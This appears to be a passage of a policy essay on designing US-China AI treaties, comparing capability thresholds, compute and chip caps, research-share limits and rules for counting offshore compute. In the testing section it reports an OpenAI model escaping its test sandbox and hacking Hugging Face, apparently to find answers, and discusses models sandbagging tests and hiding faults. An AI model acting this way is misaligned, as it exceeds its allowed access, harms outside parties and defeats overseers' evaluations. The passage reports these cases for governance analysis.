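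In the scenario, governments respond by confining AI-driven growth to jointly monitored zones and capping compute and robots. The threshold therefore only postpones the dispute over how much compute and how many robots to allow, and the two governments would resume it when each chip was worth more.

### Enforcing the deal with more chips on both sides

Even at one doubling a year, the leading power's 90 units in 2029 would become 5,760 by 2035, and the lagging power's 10 would become 640. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan for this build-up, which carries the same risk as a freeze on capability. If the rules collapsed, either government could quickly redirect the new chips to AI research. Kokotajlo accepts the danger and suggests that a state a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

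His remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. The new chips might need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland.

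Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because it expects Russia to strike back. By the same reasoning, if China cheated, the United States would leave China's data centers alone to protect its own, but the plan needs it to be willing to attack them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI would have no equally clear signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. These objections are hard to answer because the plan specifies so few responses short of destruction.

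Carrying out the threat would also leave the leader worse off than before the deal. The two sides would return to roughly 90 and 10 units, but the United States could not take back the methods it had published.

In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, concedes part of the criticism, accepting that a version of the plan that worked mainly by limiting compute would address the build-up and be easier to enforce. Replying to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then at only about 10 percent. By these estimates, political collapse is the likelier failure, and it is also the one in which the extra chips would do the most harm.

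### Who gains from a threshold

The effect on each side depends on where the threshold lies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months. Suppose that both sides advance at the same pace until they reach the limit:

| Threshold | Leading power | Lagging power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months beyond the leader's best model | stops after 4 months | can advance for 12 months |
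| At the leader's best model | stops at once | can advance for 8 months |
| Halfway between the two | gives up its last 4 months of progress | can advance for 4 months |
| 4 months below the lagging power's best | gives up its last 12 months | gives up its last 4 months |

In every row the two sides end up level, so the leader always loses its eight-month lead. If the threshold is above both sides' current capabilities, this loss is not obvious at first, because the leader gives up nothing on the day it signs and can keep improving its models until it reaches the threshold. The lagging power needs only enough chips to reach the threshold. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a commentary on the group's earlier scenario, estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put most of its compute into one project, that project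 could match the compute of a leading American company, even if China had less compute in total than the United States.

A rising ceiling takes longer to reach. If the first ceiling in the table rose by half a month's progress every month, the leader would reach it after eight months and the lagging power after two years. If it rose as fast as the lagging power could advance, the lagging power would never reach it and the gap would remain. The two governments would therefore argue about how fast the ceiling should rise, much as they would argue about the level of a parity ceiling on chips.

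A threshold below both sides' current capabilities requires each to retire models it already has. This costs much less than scrapping chips, because the chips could still run older models. But it is harder to verify than the destruction of a chip, which an inspector can watch, because nobody can prove that a company has kept no copy of a model. Inspectors could at most check that no large data center was running the model.

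Beijing's objection to permanent second place would still apply, because Plan A guarantees the United States an advantage in chips even though it makes the two countries equal in models. Washington could object to that equality.

### What tests can establish

To enforce a capability threshold, inspectors need to know when a model has crossed it, preferably before training is finished. Developers can forecast roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model's average performance, but nobody can reliably predict which particular abilities the model will have. Inspectors may therefore have no evidence of a violation until the model is finished, when its developer can copy it within hours. Under a chip cap, they can detect a violation before the chips are installed.

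Tests on finished models have weaknesses too. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can complete on their own. Kokotajlo says its benchmark had saturated by July 2026, meaning the best models passed so much of it that their scores no longer showed how fast they were improving. If the longest task in a test takes a person 20 hours, models that can handle 40-hour and 400-hour tasks will get the same score. A treaty that named a fixed test would need harder versions every few months, and both governments would have to agree on each one.

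An incident at OpenAI shows how a test can go wrong. The company gave its most advanced model a hacking test so hard that its writers were not sure anyone could pass it. The model used previously unknown software flaws to escape the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI. If the model had submitted stolen answers, its score would have overstated its skill at the test problems. It also showed an ability to escape that the test was not designed to measure. Testing a model close to a treaty threshold could cause the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent.

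For a treaty, a score that is too low is the greater problem. Companies usually want high scores to attract customers, but a company under a ceiling would want low ones, and it could train a model to do badly on the official tests. Kokotajlo worries that a capable model could also conceal its faults until it no longer needed to. Even an accurate score can become outdated. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a comment on the scenario, points out that new techniques might raise the abilities of open-weight models to dangerous levels. Because anyone can download these models, no government could recall the copies for another test.

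Such errors could easily be as large as the gap between the two countries. Suppose a treaty bans models that can complete tasks taking a skilled person 160 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If tests can understate a model's ability by a factor of four, a model that scores 40 hours may already be over the limit. To be safe, the treaty would have to ban any model that scores above 40 hours. This would set both sides back eight months, which is as long as the whole American lead. Better access does not fully solve this problem, because a tester with full use of a model can still miss some of what it can do, whereas an inspector inside a data center can count its chips almost exactly.

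Some models might not have a fixed set of abilities to test. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that learns on the job. Such a model could pass every test and acquire a forbidden skill a month later. Chinese regulators think the research is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by threats. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo, and invited critics to propose a better procedure.

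Testing also requires each state to expose its best systems to its rival, which would reveal much more of value than a chip inspection does. The testers would learn what a military model can do and where it fails. With enough access to a commercial model, they could also copy much of its ability through distillation.

Plan A would make the research public, so the rival's testers would need no special access, but the United States would lose its lead in methods. Kokotajlo's fallback is to let independent auditors see the evidence privately. He considers that much better than nothing but sees several weaknesses. Companies or governments might corrupt the auditors, researchers might disguise dangerous work as safety research, and a company could do as it liked between visits if auditors came only once a month.

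### Compute as a tripwire

Measuring compute can make a capability threshold easier to enforce, even if the treaty doesn't cap either side's stock of compute. The treaty could require developers to announce any training run above a set size and admit testers, whose findings would decide whether the run continued. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar system for a single project to build human-level AI. The project's managers would have to report at regular intervals, when compute passed set levels, and when they detected worrying abilities. Development would stop at risk thresholds they had defined in advance.

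If the tripwire were 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach it after 29 days. Testers could examine the partly trained model at that point and again each time the compute used had doubled. A run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would go through six rounds of tests, and the testers could stop it after any of them. This makes prediction much easier, because at each round they only have to judge whether one more doubling is safe.

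This could work with unequal stocks, but each side would need to know where the other's large clusters are. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If they achieved that on both sides, the leading power would still have 225,000 untraced H100-equivalents and the lagging power 25,000. Using all of them at 40 percent of peak speed, the leading power could secretly complete the same run in about 45 days, while the lagging power would need 13 months. Beijing could therefore reasonably demand a stricter search for American chips than for Chinese ones.

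A tripwire in FLOP would have to fall as algorithms improved, unlike the threshold itself. Astral Codex Ten expects that laboratories will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. At that point, a few hidden machines would be enough to break the treaty, and inspectors could no longer enforce the threshold, however well it was worded.

The treaty would still have to say what happens when American and Chinese testers disagree. If a run needed both teams' approval, as under MIRI's draft, either government could block it. If a run could continue until both teams objected, a state could protect its own dangerous run by withholding its objection. A compromise could be to pause the run for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while a third group of testers, chosen in advance, repeated the disputed test and decided whether the run could continue.

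## What is capped: training runs, chip stocks, chip production or research share

A tripwire applies to the size of a single training run, but negotiators could also apply a freeze, a ceiling or a ratio to the chips a state holds, the chips it adds each year, or the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. The choice of what to cap can matter more than the choice of formula. An equal limit of 10^25 FLOP on any one run would let the leading power keep all 90 of its units, while an equal limit of 30 units on chips would make it give up two thirds of them.

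### The largest training run

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. One is MIRI's draft, with its ban above 10^24 FLOP. The others are the pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a plan by Anthony Aguirre in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay:

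| | Training run: ban above | Training run: licence above | Speed: ban above | Speed: licence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The upper speed limits correspond to about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre. A speed limit can restrict training before the limit on run size does. A cluster at Miotti's maximum would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even running continuously at full speed. A cluster at Aguirre's maximum would need about four months, but he intends his limit to restrict how much computing an AI system can do per second while in use.

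Like MIRI's limit, these limits are the same for both powers, but the leading power can still do nine times as many runs and serve nine times as many users. Suppose each side uses a tenth of its chips for training and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the leading power could complete about 19 runs of the maximum size each year and the lagging power 2. Under a limit of 10^25, they could complete about 1,900 and 210.

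A limit on single training runs also leaves most AI research unrestricted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the runs that produced released models with their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. These final runs took about 10 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending because experiments use chips less efficiently.

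Under a limit on training runs, developers can continue their research and build up improved methods for later use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". When governments allow larger runs, developers could apply all the improved methods at once, and progress would jump. The leading power, with nine times as much compute for experiments as its rival, would probably have the larger overhang, unless the rival stole the methods.

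Governments cannot yet independently measure the size of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the data center cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant meters would be better, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

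### Why the bans differ by a factor of 1,000

Better algorithms explain little of the gap between MIRI's limit of 10^24 and Aguirre's 10^27. MIRI expects its treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Two years at that rate would justify a limit nine times lower, but the gap is a factor of 1,000, which would take more than six years.

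The two bans differ mainly because they have different purposes. Aguirre set his limit above any training run completed when he wrote, as a backstop against superintelligence. He leaves lesser dangers to other rules, including licences and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. MIRI wants its ban to stop dangerous models by itself. Because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, MIRI set its limit below the compute used to train today's best models, comparing this to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring, although it accepts that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000.

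Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure of 10^25 is also the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the figure as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The bans also count compute differently. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the compute used to prepare its data and to train any larger model it was distilled from. This favours the leading power. For example, a Chinese laboratory that spent 3 × 10^26 FLOP distilling an American model that had taken 8 × 10^26 would break the 10^27 limit. Trial models that researchers discard do not count, which also favours the leading power because it can run more of them.

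The leading power's extra chips also help it more when the limit is higher. If each power used a tenth of its chips at 40 percent of peak speed, the leading power would reach 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and the lagging power in about four hours. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the leading power would need about 19 days and the lagging power nearly six months.

### The chips a state holds

A cap on a state's stock of chips limits the total computing it can do, including experiments and services for users. But it does not limit how the state divides its chips, so the largest training run could keep growing after the stock stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Under a freeze at 90 units, the US government could direct much of the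 rest to one laboratory. Developers can also shift chips from other work to training. Epoch AI thinks this could let them keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if growth in their stocks slows.

Inspectors would have to find the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. It places another 1.1 million in China without naming a company. Satellites should reveal most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. But inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

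A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a small problem for a cap on stocks but a serious one for a low limit on training runs. If the leading power's 90 units stand for 15 million H100-equivalents, the cluster equals 0.6 units, or 6 percent of the lagging power's 10. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, it could exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours and the 10^25 limit in three days, but would need more than nine months to exceed the 10^27 limit. Negotiators who expect imperfect inspection therefore have a reason to prefer a cap on stocks or a high limit on runs, though a high limit also permits more dangerous models.

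A stock cap has no built-in bias towards either side, because the result depends on the formula.

### The chips a state adds each year

Only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, those of MIRI and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, include caps on chip production, even though production is the easiest of these quantities to watch. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. Inspectors would still need access to China's existing factories. The treaty would also have to count the new chips each state acquires, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies use.

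A production cap leaves existing stocks in place, so the leading power's margin fades only as chips wear out. The effect of an equal quota follows from a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share retired) + yearly quota

Suppose each side may add 6 units a year and owners retire a fifth of their chips annually:

| | Leading power | Lagging power | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
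| At the start | 90 | 10 | 80 | 9 to 1 |
| After 1 year | 78 | 14 | 64 | 5.6 to 1 |
| After 3 years | 60.7 | 19.8 | 41 | 3.1 to 1 |
| After 5 years | 49.7 | 23.4 | 26 | 2.1 to 1 |
| After 10 years | 36.4 | 27.9 | 9 | 1.3 to 1 |

Both stocks approach 30 units, the level at which retirements equal the quota. An equal annual quota of 6 units therefore acts as a parity ceiling of 30 that takes effect gradually, so Washington would not have to scrap working chips. The United States would still make nearly all of the sacrifice. In the earlier example, the leading power added 54 units in the past year and the lagging power added 6, so the quota would cut American additions by almost nine tenths and leave Chinese additions unchanged.

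The result also depends on how long chips last. If owners retired only a tenth of their chips each year, the gap after five years would be 47 units instead of 26. A strict quota gives owners a reason to keep chips longer, because replacements count against it. The leading power has more old chips, so it would gain more from repairs.

Limiting production would slow AI progress without stopping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. For example, if compute grew by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 2.5 (about half the rate on a logarithmic scale), task length would double every eight months instead of every four.

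### The share spent on research

A treaty could limit how companies use chips instead of limiting the number of chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, check for misuse or do safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on a more lasting arrangement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

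A 15 percent cap would cut research's share of compute to about a quarter of its current level. The proposal's hypothetical example of a company today puts 64 percent of compute into capabilities research and 19 percent into serving customers. Anthropic's actual spending was similar in 2025, when Epoch AI reports it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models, so research took about 60 percent.

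Larsen and Dean would enforce the cap through verified compute allocation disclosures. Dean and Larsen (2026) explain the procedure on a website of the same title:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the person or program responsible, and the code or data involved.
2. It converts all the chip-hours into a common unit, and then AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or something else.
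3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version. They think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be at 21, which is 40 percent more research than the cap allows. Two weak points are compute that the company uses elsewhere and research that it labels as something else.

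Research is hard to classify because many projects improve both safety and capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities research because they think missing such research is worse than overcounting it. An earlier plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, avoids much of the problem by setting minimums of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves about 5 percent for private research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so any capability advance from it would also help their competitors.

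In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) grants that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but considers them fairly easy to game. His criticism applies with more force between states. An American company might accept an American auditor, but under a treaty Chinese auditors would also want to check the logs, which reveal far more than a chip count because they point to the code and data behind every experiment.

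In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a public measure and gave the company's own figures. Anthropic also plans to admit outside evaluators. But a cap that covered only the leading laboratories would miss more than half of the world's AI compute, and companies could move research onto chips outside the system.

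### A ratio inside the percentage

If each state may use at most 15 percent of all its compute for research, a state with 90 units is allowed 13.5 and a state with 10 is allowed 1.5, a ratio of 9 to 1. Unlike the naval ratio, this one changes with the states' stocks. If the leading power doubled its chips and the lagging power did not, their research allowances would be 27 and 1.5 units.

The ratio matters because research speeds up with compute, though less than proportionally. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where both inputs are those used for research. With equal labour, nine times as much compute makes progress about 2.7 times as fast (9^0.45). This figure overstates the American advantage if rival companies repeat one another's experiments, and understates it if AI systems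 do much of the research, because the country with more compute can also run more of them.

A common percentage would also take away the lagging power's best way to compensate for having fewer chips, which is to concentrate them on research. If the leading power used 15 percent of its compute for research and the lagging power used 80 percent, they would have 13.5 and 8 units of research compute, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. A common percentage would raise the ratio to 9 to 1. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to reject it, even if it wanted research to slow down.

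As chip stocks grow, the cap limits both sides less. If the leading power now used 64 percent of its 90 units for capabilities research, that would be 57.6 units. Under a 15 percent cap, it would need a stock of 384 units to use as many for that research. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that size in about 19 months.

Negotiators could avoid the hidden ratio by restricting something other than compute. One option is a deployment lag, which would let researchers use only AI models that are at least several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to or slightly better than lags. It would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag slows it more in the long run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that companies shift resources out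 of automated AI research only after that research crosses a risk threshold.

### The same formulas applied to each object

The table below applies the formulas from earlier sections to these objects. Each pair gives the leading power's limit first. If owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, the yearly additions under parity, headroom and the ratio would eventually produce the stocks in the row above. A freeze on additions would instead let the stocks rise towards 270 and 30. The research figures start from the 13.5 and 1.5 units that a 15 percent cap allows.

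| What the treaty limits | Freeze | Parity | Headroom | Ratio of 5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | each side's own largest so far | 10^25 FLOP for both | leading power's largest so far, for both | 10^25 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips held | 90 and 10 | 30 and 30 | 90 and 30 | 90 and 54 |
| Chips added per year | 54 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 18 and 10.8 |
| Research compute | 13.5 and 1.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 8.1 |
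| Research as a share of present chips | 15% and 15% | 5% and 45% | 15% and 45% | 15% and 81% |

Equal research compute thus requires very unequal percentages, 5% for the leading power and 45% for the lagging power. As in Parrack's example, the leading power would still have far more compute for everything else, 85.5 units to the lagging power's 5.5.

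## Whose compute counts: offshore data centers and allies

All of these limits assume that each chip belongs to one state. But in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the American company Oracle runs a cluster of AI chips for the Chinese company ByteDance. The cluster could count against the cap of Malaysia, where it is located, the United States, whose company owns it, or China, whose company uses it. A treaty needs an attribution rule for such cases before it can cap anyone's compute.

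### Chips outside the two countries

American companies own more AI compute than is located in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates that American-headquartered cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, or 80 percent. Most estimates of the share on American soil are between 72 and 75 percent, so a noticeable part of what these companies own must be abroad.

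Some of it is in Europe, where Microsoft announced in April 2025 that it would expand its data center capacity by 40 percent in two years. The largest plans are in the Gulf. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a May 2025 agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At Colossus's power draw, five gigawatts would run about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If 90 units again stand for 15 million H100-equivalents, the finished campus would hold 20 units, twice as many as the lagging power has.

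Chinese companies mostly rent their offshore compute. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up such arrangements and estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). King thinks the figure is probably nearer 670,000, but can rule out only figures above 9 million, the total on the commercial rental market.

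Counting rented chips lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute from a little over 8 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents with rented chips and about 1.8 million without them. The American stock is 15 million. The Institute for Progress, cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), gives a lower rented share, 23 percent of China's compute in 2026, but says it could reach 32 percent in 2027.

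Chinese developers appear able to use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* reports that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, which needs less powerful chips.

America's allies have compute of their own, though not much. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*. They found no major AI cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

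### Four attribution rules

A treaty could attribute compute by territory (where the chips are), by ownership (whose company owns them) or by user (whose company runs jobs on them). An alliance rule adds the compute of each side's allies to its own. Suppose that the world has 100 units of compute:

- 72 are in the United States, where American companies own and use them.
- 8 are in allied states, with local owners and users.
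- 10 are in the Gulf, owned and used by American companies.
- 7 are in China, owned and used by Chinese companies.
- 3 are in Malaysia, where a local company owns them and rents them to Chinese companies.

| Attribution rule | United States | China | Ratio | Units that count for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 72 | 7 | 10.3 to 1 | 21 |
| Ownership | 82 | 7 | 11.7 to 1 | 11 |
| User | 82 | 10 | 8.2 to 1 | 8 |
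| User, with allies added | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 0 |

A rule that counts compute by territory is the easiest to check, because inspectors can see which country a data center is in without contracts or customer lists. It is also the easiest to evade, since companies can build or rent across a border. Under a parity ceiling of 30 units, the United States would have to remove 42 units from its territory, but their owners could ship them to the Gulf instead of scrapping them. Running them there would take about 10 gigawatts of power, or two campuses the size of the one planned in Abu Dhabi. American companies would still be using 82 units. The US government would like this rule if the ceiling were low. Chinese companies could also go abroad, but most of the chips there are American, and the US government can restrict who rents them.

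Counting chips by owner would suit Beijing best, since it includes every American-owned chip in the Gulf and none of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The obvious way to evade this rule is to sell a data center to a local company and rent it back. Ownership may also be unclear when no one is trying to evade the rule. Garcia Herrero reports that 84 percent of data center capacity in Southeast Asia is colocation, where one company owns the building and others install their servers in it. The treaty would have to specify that it means the owner of the chips, not of the building. If an American company owned the 3 units in Malaysia, as at Johor, the ratio by ownership would be 12.1 to 1, and chips used by Chinese companies would count toward the American cap.

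A user rule suits Washington because it adds the chips China rents to China's total and, in this example, leaves the American total at 82. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know every large customer of every large data center. Tan notes that customers can evade this by hiding behind shell companies, disguising their location with virtual private networks, or splitting one training run between several data centers so that no single provider sees its full size.

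The United States could exploit a user rule as well. Its cloud companies serve foreign customers, and the compute those customers use would not count as American. If foreign customers outside China used 20 of the 82 units, the ratio would fall to 6.2 to 1, and American companies would have a reason to exaggerate their foreign business. Negotiators would also have to decide who the user of a model is. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. If a Brazilian company rents an American server to run a Chinese model, the user would naturally be Brazil, but an American negotiator might want to count the compute as China's.

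Beijing can fairly object to counting rented chips in full, because its rival can take them away. If relations collapsed, a Chinese company could lose the chips it rents in Malaysia within months, while chips in Shanghai would still work.

The alliance rule adds 8 units to the American side and nothing to the Chinese side, so China would favour it under any fixed ceiling. The rule also gives both powers a reason to rely on partners that are not formal allies. If a Gulf company owned and used its own chips, they would count toward neither side's total, even if the company ran research for an American laboratory.

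These preferences can change with the formula. A fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with the leader held at its present level, would cap China at 43 units if compute is counted by territory and 54 if allies are included. Representative Moolenaar's plan would stop chip sales to China when the American lead falls below 10 to 1. In this example, it would allow sales under the territory and ownership rules and forbid them under the other two.

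Some published ratios count the two countries by different rules. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so it counts the United States by territory and China by use. In the example, that would give 72 to 10, or 7.2 to 1, a smaller US lead than under any single rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried once to allocate compute to nearly every country in the world, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, made up the first tier and could import advanced chips without a cap. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo made up the third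 and could import practically none.

Everyone else, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, was in the second tier. Each country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which Rhodium Group equates to about 50,000 H100s. A government that aligned its export rules with Washington's could get up to twice as much, but no country could move up to the first tier. The basic allowance was the same whatever a country's size, so it was a parity ceiling for more than a hundred states that had not agreed to it.

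The allowance covered local buyers. American cloud companies that passed a government security review could build in second-tier countries without using up the host's allowance. They had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. In the 100-unit example, American companies own 82 units, so they could have placed about 20 in the second tier but fewer than 6 in a single country. They would have had to divide their 10 Gulf units between at least two states.

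The rule thus counted chips by territory when a local company bought them and by ownership when an American cloud company did. This closed the loophole in a purely territorial count, because American companies could not move most of their compute abroad and a host country could not become a great AI power by inviting them in.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Most of the rule's text was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The Abu Dhabi agreement, also made in May 2025, shows how far policy had moved. It provided for ten times as many chips in one year as the rule would have let the UAE's own buyers import in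 three, although chips for approved American companies would not have counted against that allowance.

### Closing the rental route

While the Diffusion Rule's status was unsettled, American law restricted Chinese companies from buying advanced chips abroad but did little to restrict them from renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the Commerce Department restated this requirement on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, where the end of the Diffusion Rule had left people unsure which requirements still applied.

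Renting the same chips was usually legal. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The act would let the government treat remote access to a chip like an export of the chip. The pressure grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, 华尔街见闻 reports. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

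The result was the regulation of 19 November, which set a threshold for the compute that a data center may provide to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) says the regulation is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. It is almost purely a user rule. Chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data center abroad will exceed the threshold, and a customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies to the combined compute of linked data centers, so splitting a job between linked sites does not avoid it. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

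The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. On 23 November, the department blacklisted seven companies in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia then told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments.

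Chinese companies may still be able to rent compute inside the United States. Tan explains that when an American company sells chips to another American company at home, there is no export for the bureau to license, and the new regulation also works through exports and transfers. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington steers Chinese customers towards large American cloud companies. Under a treaty, these companies could report how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, giving inspectors a record that shell companies in Southeast Asia would not provide.

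### Allied forces in earlier treaties

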